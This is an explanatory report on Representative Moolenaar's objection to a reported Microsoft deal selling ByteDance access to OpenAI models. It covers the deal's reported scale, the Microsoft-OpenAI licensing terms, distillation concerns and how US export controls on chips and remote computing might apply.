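# John Moolenaar's call for Microsoft not to sell AI to ByteDance

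## What Moolenaar said and what prompted it

On 18 November 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan, called on Microsoft not to sell artificial intelligence (AI) tools to ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok. Moolenaar chairs the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which deals with competition with China. The committee published his call in a short press release, *Moolenaar: Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance* (2026).

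Moolenaar was responding to a news story published earlier the same day, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* (2026). The technology news outlet reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more on Microsoft's cloud services, mainly to use AI models made by the American company OpenAI. It cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. The Next Web, another technology outlet, said it had not independently verified the story; ChinaTechNews.com reposted its summary as *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). The committee also relied on press reports and added no facts of its own about the deal. The public evidence for the November talks and the sum involved therefore comes from those two unnamed people.

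### The committee and the three companies

The House set up the Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party on 10 January 2023, according to Wikipedia's *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition*. Its task is to investigate the threats that the party poses to the United States, Ripon Advance reported in 2024, when Speaker Mike Johnson made Moolenaar chairman. Moolenaar, a former chemist and school administrator, has sat in the House since 2015, according to Voteview's *MOOLENAAR, John (1961-)*. Ro Khanna of California has been the committee's ranking member, or senior Democrat, since January 2026.

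Microsoft rents out computing and sells access to AI models through Azure, its cloud service. It is also a major investor in OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft and OpenAI Announce Revised Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties* (2026). When the two companies amended their agreement in April 2026, Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products, Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported. OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies from using its models. Microsoft does not apply the same restrictions, according to The Information, so Chinese companies that want those models have a reason to use Azure.

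ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, is becoming a major spender on AI infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *ByteDance seeks US$20 billion in its largest ever offshore loan*. It also builds its own AI, including the Seedream image-generation models. Much of the argument over the sale arises because ByteDance both competes with OpenAI and buys its models.

### What a buyer of AI models gets

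An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. According to press accounts, ByteDance would access OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Its software would send requests to a model on Microsoft's computers and receive the answers, while the weights would stay on those computers.

Customer service is a common use of such a model. Airbnb, for example, powers customer service tools with Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). A travel company can buy access to a model, in which case its software sends each guest's question to the seller's computers and receives a reply. The company pays by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. It can instead download an open-weight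 model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to take, as Alibaba has done with many versions of Qwen. The difference matters when a government wants to stop a customer from using a model, because a seller of access can refuse the next request, but a company that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the developer later decides.

A buyer of model access keeps the model's answers and can use them to train another model, which is called distillation. In written testimony for a Select Committee hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said that Chinese developers open fraudulent accounts, send a model questions in bulk, and train their own models on the replies, in breach of the seller's terms of service. A customer with a large paid contract would not need fraudulent accounts. The Information's two sources said that OpenAI has complained to Microsoft in recent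 months that Chinese firms are distilling its models, and that the deal with ByteDance has angered OpenAI. The Information did not report that ByteDance itself had distilled any models.

### The claims in the statement

The committee's press release, outside its quotation from Moolenaar, mentions "serious concerns over American companies helping China catch up" with the United States in AI. To test that concern, an assessor has to compare what ByteDance could do with OpenAI's models and what it could do with only its own models and those of its other suppliers. If ByteDance only runs OpenAI's models inside its products, the benefit lasts as long as it keeps paying, but if it trains on their answers, it can keep some of the benefit after the contract ends. The press release doesn't mention this kind of training, known as distillation, though OpenAI was reportedly worried about it. *TikTok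 owner nears $500 million deal for Microsoft servers* (Bangura, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner about four hours before the press release, opened with that worry.

Moolenaar then said that ByteDance "works hand-in-hand with the Chinese Communist Party", without giving evidence in the statement. The phrase could refer to a legal duty that any company in China would have. Nextgov noted that policy analysts often cite a 2017 Chinese law requiring domestic companies to assist state intelligence work. But "hand-in-hand" suggests willing and regular cooperation, a stronger charge that needs evidence about ByteDance in particular.

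Moolenaar's remaining claim concerns Microsoft. He called it unacceptable that a company with "crucial contracts with the Pentagon" should "arm" ByteDance with advanced technologies, and objected to American firms "playing both sides" of the AI race. Whether Microsoft holds important defence contracts, and whether they restrict its other customers, are factual questions. The rest is a judgement about how a defence supplier ought to behave, which no finding about the deal could prove or refute. By using the word "arm", Moolenaar also treats model access as the delivery of a weapon, which assumes an answer to the question of what ByteDance would gain.

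The objection fits Moolenaar's record. When ByteDance placed TikTok's American business in a majority American-owned joint venture, he promised that the committee would examine the deal and asked whether China could still influence the app's algorithm, according to The Standard's *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress*. In July 2026 he and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, wrote to the delivery company DoorDash about its use of Chinese AI, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). In September he rejected calls for an AI agreement with China, saying the real danger was trusting the Communist Party, in a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP (2026). He has thus opposed both American purchases of Chinese AI and sales of American AI to Chinese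 companies. Because his opposition to the ByteDance sale follows from that general position, it is weak evidence about the terms or dangers of this deal, especially since the committee was still asking Microsoft for the details when he spoke.

### The chairman's opinion and the committee's request

In Moolenaar's opinion, "Microsoft should not sell AI tools to ByteDance." The committee separately said it had asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing on the potential deal. Neither was an order, so Microsoft could have signed a contract without disobeying either.

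The word "bipartisan" refers to the briefing, at which Microsoft would explain the deal to Republicans and Democrats together. It does not show that the Democrats share the chairman's conclusion. As of 20 November, the Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Press Releases* included nothing about Microsoft or ByteDance. The Democrats had announced several joint actions with Moolenaar that month, including, on 4 November, a request to the Air Force for a briefing and, on 17 November, an investigation of Mercedes-Benz. Since they usually publicise their joint work, the lack of a press release suggests that Moolenaar issued this statement alone.

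It is unclear from Khanna's record what he would say. At the April hearing he pressed witnesses on the implications of distillation, so he knows the problem that reportedly troubles OpenAI, according to the Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). But he was the only Democrat on the committee to vote against the 2024 bill that forced ByteDance to divest TikTok, and he later led efforts in the House to delay the law, according to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with 'economic patriotism' agenda to lead Democrats* (2026). He has also been open to sales of the H200, an Nvidia AI chip, to China, according to New India Abroad's *Ro Khanna open to Nvidia H200 sales*.

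### A sale to an existing customer

The Information had described the $500 million as spending on top of an "already large contract". But the committee wrote in the press release that Microsoft was in talks to sell cloud services to ByteDance and to allow it to use OpenAI's models, so a reader could easily conclude that ByteDance did not yet have them. The Reuters summary in CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026) gives the same impression, since it mentions only that Microsoft "could allow" the use.

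Earlier reporting supports this. In June, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026) quoted unnamed people as saying that ByteDance had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Constantin (2026) wrote in *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* that most of that money went on OpenAI's models.

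Moolenaar's demand can therefore be read in two ways. Literally, it covers everything Microsoft sells to ByteDance in AI, including existing business, but read alongside the briefing request, which concerns only "this potential deal", it covers just the expansion. If Microsoft dropped the expansion but kept ByteDance's current access to OpenAI's models, that would do little to prevent ByteDance from distilling the models or using them in other ways.

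### Events up to 6 December 2026

- **16 April.** The Select Committee held a hearing on what it called China's campaign to steal America's AI edge.
- **27 April.** Microsoft and OpenAI announced their amended agreement.
- **17 June.** Bloomberg reported on the scale of ByteDance's spending with Microsoft.
- **16 November.** The United States began to require data centre operators in countries including Singapore and Malaysia to obtain a licence for advanced AI chips. The rule targets Chinese firms that rent such chips remotely.
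- **17 November.** Bloomberg reported that banks had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips, which ByteDance would have used in a Malaysian data centre.
- **18 November.** The Information reported the November talks. The Washington Examiner followed at 12:41 pm Washington time, and the Select Committee published Moolenaar's statement at 4:42 pm. CNA carried the Reuters story about the briefing request that evening.
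- **6 December.** News searches up to this date turned up no announcement that the companies had signed the deal or dropped it, and no report that Microsoft had given the briefing.

The same searches found no public reply to Moolenaar from Microsoft, OpenAI or ByteDance. Companies often answer congressional committees in private, so the lack of a public reply doesn't prove that Microsoft ignored the request.

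Microsoft did answer publicly in an earlier case. In a July 2024 letter, Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the Biden administration for a classified briefing on Microsoft's partnership with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). They feared that American technology would pass through G42 to the Chinese Communist Party. Microsoft was investing $1.5 billion in G42, and a second phase of the deal involved transferring export-restricted chips and model weights (The Japan Times, 2024). Within two days of the letter, Microsoft said it was working closely with the US administration (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, 2024). The lawmakers had sent that request to the White House, which was already dealing with the company, whereas in November 2026 the committee addressed Microsoft directly about a sale in which,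 according to press accounts, the weights would stay on Microsoft's own computers.

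## Establishing what Microsoft sells to ByteDance and who can refuse

ByteDance has bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft since at least March 2024. Neither Microsoft nor ByteDance has publicly described the sales, so outsiders know of them mainly from three news reports that rely on unnamed sources. The evidence on who controls the models is firmer, because Microsoft and OpenAI have announced the main terms of their partnership.

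### How much ByteDance spends

The earliest figure comes from The Information's *TikTok Spending Drove Microsoft's Booming AI Business* (2024). As of March 2024, TikTok was paying nearly $20 million a month for OpenAI's models through Microsoft, according to one person who had seen internal financial documents. That was close to a quarter of Microsoft's revenue from reselling the models, which was then about $83 million a month, or $1 billion a year.

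Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, wrote at the time that Microsoft could lose this income. The US government was threatening to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and ByteDance was developing its own models and chips, which might replace what it bought.

ByteDance remained a Microsoft customer, and by June 2026 it had become a larger one. Only some of the people who described its purchases to Bloomberg Law said its combined spending on AI and cloud services was on course to pass $1 billion a year. If they are right, ByteDance alone now pays Microsoft about as much as all the buyers of OpenAI's models on Azure were paying in early 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment on the story, and ByteDance did not respond.

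The companies had not completed the November deal by the day after The Information reported it, according to Lü (2026), *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同*, a short item in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that relied on unspecified market reports. Lü also reported an estimate that ByteDance spends nearly $1 billion a year without the new deal. This is close to Bloomberg's figure but may be derived from it.

| Report | Customer | Amount | What the money buys | Basis |
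|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 2024 | TikTok | Nearly $20 million a month in March 2024 | OpenAI's models | One person who saw internal documents |
| Bloomberg Law, June 2026 | ByteDance | On track for more than $1 billion a year | AI and cloud services | Some of several unnamed people |
| The Information, November 2026 | ByteDance | About $500 million more | Cloud services, primarily OpenAI's models | Two people with knowledge of the talks |

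The reports overlap a little in authorship. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* names the three reporters on the November story, including Aaron Holmes, who also wrote the 2024 story. Bloomberg's story came from a different newsroom. Both newsrooms describe ByteDance as a very large buyer of OpenAI's models, so an assessor can rely on that description.

The growth of the spending is harder to establish because the 2024 and 2026 figures cover different things. The 2024 figure, $20 million a month or $240 million a year, covers one app, TikTok, and one product. The 2026 figure of $1 billion is about four times as large, but it covers the whole of ByteDance and includes ordinary cloud services, so part of the increase may come only from a wider count. Some real growth is still likely. Bloomberg's sources said that ByteDance largely used OpenAI's models,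 and if those models account for even half of the $1 billion, ByteDance spends about twice as much on them as TikTok did in March 2024. Its use of the models may have grown faster or more slowly than its spending, because the price of a token changes.

The $500 million is the hardest figure to interpret because neither The Information, in its public summary, nor Lü gave a period for it. Large cloud customers often commit to spending a sum over several years. If ByteDance spent the whole amount in one year, its payments to Microsoft would rise by about half. If it spread the spending over three years, it would pay about $167 million more a year, an increase of roughly a sixth. Over five years, the increase would be about a tenth. An assessor who wants to know how much the deal would expand ByteDance's access should therefore ask Microsoft how long the contract runs before asking anything else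 about the price.

### What ByteDance does with the models

Bloomberg's reporters could not find out how ByteDance uses the models it buys on Azure. People familiar with the Chinese customers' business told them that much of those customers' spending supports expansion outside China. Microsoft markets the models for uses from software development to automated customer service, and a company with apps in many countries needs plenty of both.

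Lü was more specific, saying that Microsoft believes ByteDance mainly uses OpenAI's models for tasks that include software development. Lü did not explain what Microsoft based this belief on. It is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since programmers in Beijing can write software for an app that only foreigners use. But the two descriptions raise different concerns. Using a model to answer TikTok users' complaints in Brazil gives ByteDance a cheaper help desk, while using one to write software could also help the engineers who build ByteDance's own AI.

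ByteDance has its own AI, including Doubao, a chatbot widely used in China. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that also spends heavily on models through Azure, told Bloomberg Law that its core products do not rely on outside models. ByteDance made no similar statement.

### From a ByteDance office to Singapore and back

Microsoft operates several groups of data centres near Beijing and Shanghai, and must work with local partners to sell its products in China. People familiar with its arrangement with OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that, under the companies' agreements, Microsoft keeps OpenAI's models out of the country for fear that someone could steal the intellectual property. Customers in China use the models over the internet, from data centres in other countries such as Singapore. Bloomberg's sources are the only public basis for this account of where the models run.

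Suppose, then, that a ByteDance programmer in Beijing wants to know why a piece of TikTok's video-upload software keeps crashing. A request would go roughly as follows:

1. The programmer's coding tool puts the faulty code and a question into a message, and attaches a digital key that identifies ByteDance's account.
2. The message travels over the internet to a Microsoft data centre in Singapore, where Azure checks the key.
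3. Microsoft's computers split the message into tokens and run them through the model's weights. The model produces its answer one token at a time.
4. Azure sends the answer back to Beijing and charges ByteDance for the tokens in both the question and the answer.
5. The coding tool displays the answer, and ByteDance can store it.

ByteDance receives text, in this case an explanation of the fault and some corrected code. It never holds the weights or the software that runs the model, so it cannot set up its own copy in Beijing. Microsoft receives whatever ByteDance's staff put into their questions, which may include ByteDance's code.

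Keeping the models in Singapore makes it harder for anyone in China to steal the weights, but it does not restrict the answers sent to Beijing. The arrangement therefore addresses OpenAI's fear of theft but not its complaint about distillation, because a customer can distil a model using only its answers.

Many requests may never pass through China. If much of the spending supports ByteDance's business abroad, some of the people and programs using the models are presumably abroad too, and a request from an office in London to a data centre in Singapore would involve China only because of who owns the customer. None of the three reports breaks the spending down by the country the requests come from. Microsoft would know at least where it sends its bills and where the traffic enters its network, so the Select Committee could reasonably ask about this in its briefing.

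### What the China business is worth to Microsoft

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that China accounted for only about 1.5% of the company's revenue in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law. *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window open*, an August 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, gives 2024 as the year Microsoft disclosed the figure, so it may cover a slightly earlier period. Neither outlet reported whether the 1.5% includes what Chinese companies pay for models that run in Singapore. If it doesn't, the figure understates Microsoft's revenue from Chinese customers.

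Microsoft's AI sales to China have grown very quickly from an unknown base. In July 2025 Judson Althoff, then the company's chief commercial officer, told an internal sales meeting that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory. Azure's AI revenue in China had about tripled in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, after growing fivefold (a 400% rise) the year before, for an increase of about fifteenfold over the two years.

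In the middle of 2025, at least, Althoff, the head of sales, treated this business with Chinese AI companies as an achievement. He told the staff that the world's best AI came from the west coast of the United States and the east coast of China, and that "the one company bringing those two places together is Microsoft." Executives at sales meetings have good reason to present growth favorably, and Althoff gave percentages without dollar amounts. But Bloomberg's reporters had read a transcript, so the evidence for Microsoft's attitude is better than the evidence for most of the figures. In November 2026, Moolenaar accused Microsoft of "playing both sides", which describes much the same position.

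In other respects, Microsoft has been withdrawing from China. It has closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures there in five years, according to corporate filings that Reuters examined, and five company sources described a strategy of retreat. One of them said Microsoft had considered leaving the country in 2023 because some executives thought it was taking too much geopolitical risk for too little return, but stressed that the company has no current plans to leave.

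The Chinese state was a poor customer for Microsoft. Beijing has pushed the use of domestic software since 2017, and five of the six government guides to buying computer systems that Reuters reviewed did not recommend Microsoft. The sixth listed a special version of Windows for the Chinese government, with extra requirements on its use. Private companies with customers abroad were a better market. ByteDance and the clothing retailer Shein use Azure to manage data in compliance with foreign regulations, two company sources said, and Microsoft could also offer such companies Western AI models. Three people said that by the mid-2020s helping Chinese firms expand abroad had become Microsoft's largest business connected with China, though two of them added that it was still small by the company's standards.

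Microsoft stayed in China partly because it had built up profitable work for companies like ByteDance, three people told Reuters. Two of them also cited its wish to keep access to Chinese engineers. Alain Crozier, who ran Microsoft's China operations until 2021, said new work such as serving ByteDance had also helped Microsoft keep staff, as turnover fell from about 17% to under 10%. A Microsoft spokesperson did not address questions about the company's deliberations about staying, but said it remains committed to the Chinese market.

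Microsoft could thus refuse ByteDance without losing much of its total revenue, but doing so would weaken one of its main reasons for being in China. It would probably resist a request to drop ByteDance more strongly than the 1.5% figure suggests.

### The China policies of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, doesn't sell them to companies in China, and neither does OpenAI with its own models. Bloomberg Law reported that this is because they fear intellectual property theft and harmful uses.

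*OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, July 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation in which OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

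OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had already suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba in June, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. The API lets a customer's software send requests to OpenAI's models.

So OpenAI has refused to sell in China but has served some companies with Chinese owners. Its decisions have depended at least partly on where the customer is registered, and it has made exceptions in both directions. Bloomberg describes Tencent as a significant buyer of models through Azure, and the Financial Times describes it as a direct customer of OpenAI in Singapore. OpenAI's reported anger over ByteDance therefore seems unlikely to be a general objection to Chinese ownership. It may reflect something about ByteDance in particular, the size of the deal, a change of policy during 2026, or the fact that Microsoft would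 receive the money.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and a variety of other companies' models in China, but not Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg. A Chinese customer of Azure can therefore buy GPT models but not Claude, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells in China itself. Bloomberg did not report who made the decision about Claude. It attributed Microsoft's freedom over the GPT models to a "unique partnership" with OpenAI, and the most likely explanation for the difference is that Anthropic never gave Microsoft the same freedom.

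### What Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI allows

OpenAI's *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026), issued in February, says that customers can buy API access to OpenAI's models either from Microsoft or directly from OpenAI. Each seller has its own customers and, as the Chinese sales show, its own rules about whom to accept.

Microsoft can sell OpenAI's technology itself because it holds a licence to it. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (October 2025), Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It also keeps its rights to the models' weights and to the inference code, the software that runs a trained model to produce answers. With both, Microsoft can run an OpenAI model on its own computers and answer ByteDance's requests without passing them to OpenAI.

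The October terms treat OpenAI's research differently. The companies define research as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. Microsoft's rights to these methods end in 2030, or sooner if an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. This earlier deadline does not apply to the weights or the inference code, so a declaration of AGI would not by itself end Microsoft's ability to serve ByteDance.

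Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again on 27 April 2026, and both published the same summary, Microsoft on its blog and OpenAI as *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026). Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can now grant the same rights to others and work with Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft can still use and sell the models. OpenAI can also offer all its products on any company's cloud. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses.

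The April amendment also changed who profits from a sale to ByteDance. Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI, so under the published terms OpenAI would receive none of the $500 million. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a cap and until 2030. If ByteDance used the models' answers to build a better competing model, OpenAI would be hurt by the competition without having received a share of the sale.

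Microsoft would share in that loss as a shareholder. In October 2025 it held roughly 27% of OpenAI's business, a stake the companies valued at about $135 billion. If it still owns about that much, it would bear around a quarter of any fall in OpenAI's value but keep all the revenue from Azure. Microsoft therefore has some reason to prevent ByteDance from copying the models, but less than OpenAI has. An assessor weighing OpenAI's complaints should consider both that the company knows its models better than any outsider and that it stands to gain commercially if Microsoft turns a customer away.

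### Whether OpenAI has a veto

The companies did not mention a right for OpenAI to reject Microsoft's customers, or any limit on the countries where Microsoft may sell, in any of the three announcements. This is some evidence that neither exists, but the announcements are short summaries and the contract is confidential, so it could include a veto that neither company chose to publicise.

The companies' behaviour is better evidence of who can refuse a sale. Microsoft sets its own policies on selling the GPT models in China, according to Bloomberg Law, and its sales there grew for years while OpenAI declined to sell. OpenAI complained to Microsoft in private about Chinese customers, which it probably wouldn't have needed to do if it could reject them. When OpenAI objected to Alibaba-affiliated users who bought from it directly, it suspended them.

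On the public evidence, OpenAI most likely has no right to block a sale to ByteDance. The Information reported that OpenAI was angry about the sale, which would be odd if OpenAI had chosen to permit it. Still, OpenAI may have a veto and not be using it, to keep good relations with Microsoft, which it relies on for computing.

The contract seems to contain one restriction concerning China, a reported rule that keeps the models out of Chinese data centres. The two companies evidently considered China when they negotiated, but nothing public indicates that they agreed on who may use the models.

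OpenAI could also keep a new model from ByteDance by not releasing it, but then its other customers wouldn't get it either. Negotiating with Microsoft would be more practical. The partners rewrote their agreement in October 2025 and again six months later, so a future version could quite conceivably include a clause on Chinese customers. Microsoft would want something in return, and its current rights last until 2032. Bloomberg could not establish what changes to Microsoft's policy, if any, OpenAI had asked for.

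Unless the government intervenes, the decision to sell therefore rests with Microsoft. The company already chooses among Chinese customers. Within China, it sells AI models only to established companies, not individual developers, in keeping with local regulations. It can turn down the additional $500 million by not signing. Whether it could also end ByteDance's existing access depends on a contract that neither company has published.

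## Checking whether US law allows the sale

No US rule in force in early December 2026 clearly forbids Microsoft from selling ByteDance access to OpenAI's models. The main doubt comes from a November 2026 rule about chips in overseas data centres, which could be read as requiring Microsoft to have a licence for the computers in Singapore that process ByteDance's requests.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. An exporter has to check what it is supplying, who will receive it, where it is going and what the recipient will do with it. Any one of these can mean the exporter needs a licence. A company supplying AI can sell a customer chips, rent it time on chips, give it a model's weights or answer its requests with a model, and BIS treats each of these differently.

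### Chips

A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). BIS (2026) confirmed this in guidance on 31 May. The requirement dates from November 2023 and also covers subsidiaries abroad, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). A seller would therefore need a licence to ship the chips to a ByteDance office in Ireland, whether or not ByteDance is on a blacklist.

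BIS can approve exports that require a licence. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse applications to send certain chips to China and introduced case-by-case review. Applicants must have customer checks that guard against unauthorised remote access.

The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added a licence requirement for exporters sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore keep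 equipping its Singapore data centres without this particular licence, which a Singaporean competitor would need.

### Rented computing

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips were able to rent access to them abroad. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

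The November rule restricts such rentals by controlling the supply of chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. This applies to data centres in any foreign country, and the exemption for American companies does not apply. A data centre operator also needs a licence if it takes on such a customer after buying its chips. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will decide applications case by case.

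"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It would take about 760 H100s to reach the threshold, or a smaller number of newer chips. The rule counts data centres together if they share their computing as one system, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them.

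This part of the rule requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. TikTok's feed is one such system. ByteDance could apparently keep renting chips abroad to pick videos, but it could not use them to train a chatbot unless the operator had a licence.

BIS (2026) said in its press release that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip exports. The rule's stated concern is that Chinese companies could use this computing power to train and run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicted that the rule would hurt Chinese companies that train their models in countries like Malaysia and Thailand.

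### Weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a control on model weights in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed-weight models (those with unpublished weights) if training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations.

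The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied countries, the Trump administration announced that it would not apply the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it and removed category 4E091, which covered model weights, from the export regulations. As of December 2026, no published control applies specifically to model weights, although the United States has tightened its controls on the chips that run them.

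The control on model weights would not have covered ByteDance's purchase in any case, because the weights stay with Microsoft. The control could have affected Microsoft, which had to move the weights to Singapore before it could run OpenAI's models there.

### Model access

BIS has no rule specifically on access to AI models. The closest guidance is a series of advisory opinions on hosted software, which customers use over a network. Wiley summarises them as holding that a company exports nothing when it keeps the software on an American server and lets foreigners use it from abroad. This applies only if the foreign users cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

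Microsoft's arrangement with ByteDance looks much like this, since ByteDance receives only text. One difference weakens the comparison: the server is in Singapore, while the opinions dealt with servers in the United States. Wiley thinks the November rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

### Working through a rental in Malaysia

Aolani Cloud, a company based in Singapore, wanted to borrow $480 million to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia. ByteDance would have used the chips remotely, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (2026).

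The arrangement involves two transactions, the sale of chips to Aolani and Aolani's rental of computing to ByteDance. Aolani does not appear to be a Chinese company, so it could argue that the 2023 requirement for Chinese buyers does not apply. That argument could fail, because BIS's wording covers chips "for" companies headquartered in China, which might include chips in a data centre built for ByteDance. Whether older projects like this one are lawful is disputed. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's assertions about earlier data centres with Chinese customers significant but contestable.

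Aolani's supplier needs a licence to ship new chips to Malaysia, whoever the customer is, because Malaysia is one of the five countries and Aolani has no American parent.

How ByteDance uses the chips can also create a licence requirement. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, $480 million would buy 9,600. Even if they were no faster than H100s, together they would exceed the threshold more than twelve times over. The supplier would therefore need a licence for ByteDance's use too, unless ByteDance used the chips only to recommend videos. The Malaysian requirement would apply in either case.

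So the project is legal if BIS grants a licence, and the lenders cannot know whether it will. Bankers at five of the lenders discussed pulling out, and some called the loan dead, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports*. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders to deliver the project within the rule. Other projects soon had the same problem. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 25 November that four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though nobody had reported a cancellation.

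### Working through a query in Singapore

Suppose ByteDance queries an OpenAI model on Microsoft's computers in Singapore. ByteDance receives neither chips nor model weights. ByteDance's Chinese headquarters would matter if Microsoft were selling it chips, but BIS has not treated the use of hosted software as an export. Singapore is one of the five countries, but Microsoft, as an American company, is exempt from that requirement if the reports are filed.

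The remaining issue is how the chips are used. The November rule requires a licence for chips in a data centre that gives a Chinese company significant computing power, and being a US company does not exempt Microsoft.

ByteDance probably also exceeds the threshold of 760 H100 chips. Renting that many around the clock would cost about $13 million a year, assuming $2 an hour for each chip. ByteDance was reportedly on track to spend more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft, largely on OpenAI's models. If computing makes up even a small part of what Microsoft charges, ByteDance's requests keep more than 760 H100s busy. Microsoft could reply that the chips serve many customers at once and that none are reserved for ByteDance, but the parts of the rule that BIS has summarised don't cover how to count shared chips.

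The outcome therefore depends on whether answering a customer's requests counts as giving it access to computing power. The wording is broad enough to include this, because it covers indirect access and computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. Microsoft's chips perform calculations for ByteDance each time they process one of its requests. BIS was worried about Chinese companies running advanced models as well as training them.

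The narrower reading fits the purpose of the rule better. BIS wrote that the restrictions would undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. A company that rents a chip can train its own models on it, whereas a company that queries GPT can only ask questions and keep the answers. In its summary, BIS describes data centres that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute" and does not mention customers who buy a finished model's answers. If BIS had meant to end its old position on hosted software, it would probably have said so plainly.

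Moolenaar's statements are weak evidence for the same conclusion. He welcomed the rule on the day of its release, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), and mentioned only chips. Two days later he called on Microsoft not to sell to ByteDance, but did not suggest that the sale needed a licence.

The rule most likely does not apply to a customer who buys only model access, but the text is unclear enough that Microsoft should not rely on this reading for a $500 million contract without asking BIS. Microsoft can first check BIS's published frequently asked questions about the rule, and it can request an advisory opinion on its own case. If the rule does apply, Microsoft would need a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving ByteDance from Singapore at the present scale. It might instead be able to move the work to the United States,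 because the rule covers chips that are exported or transferred abroad.

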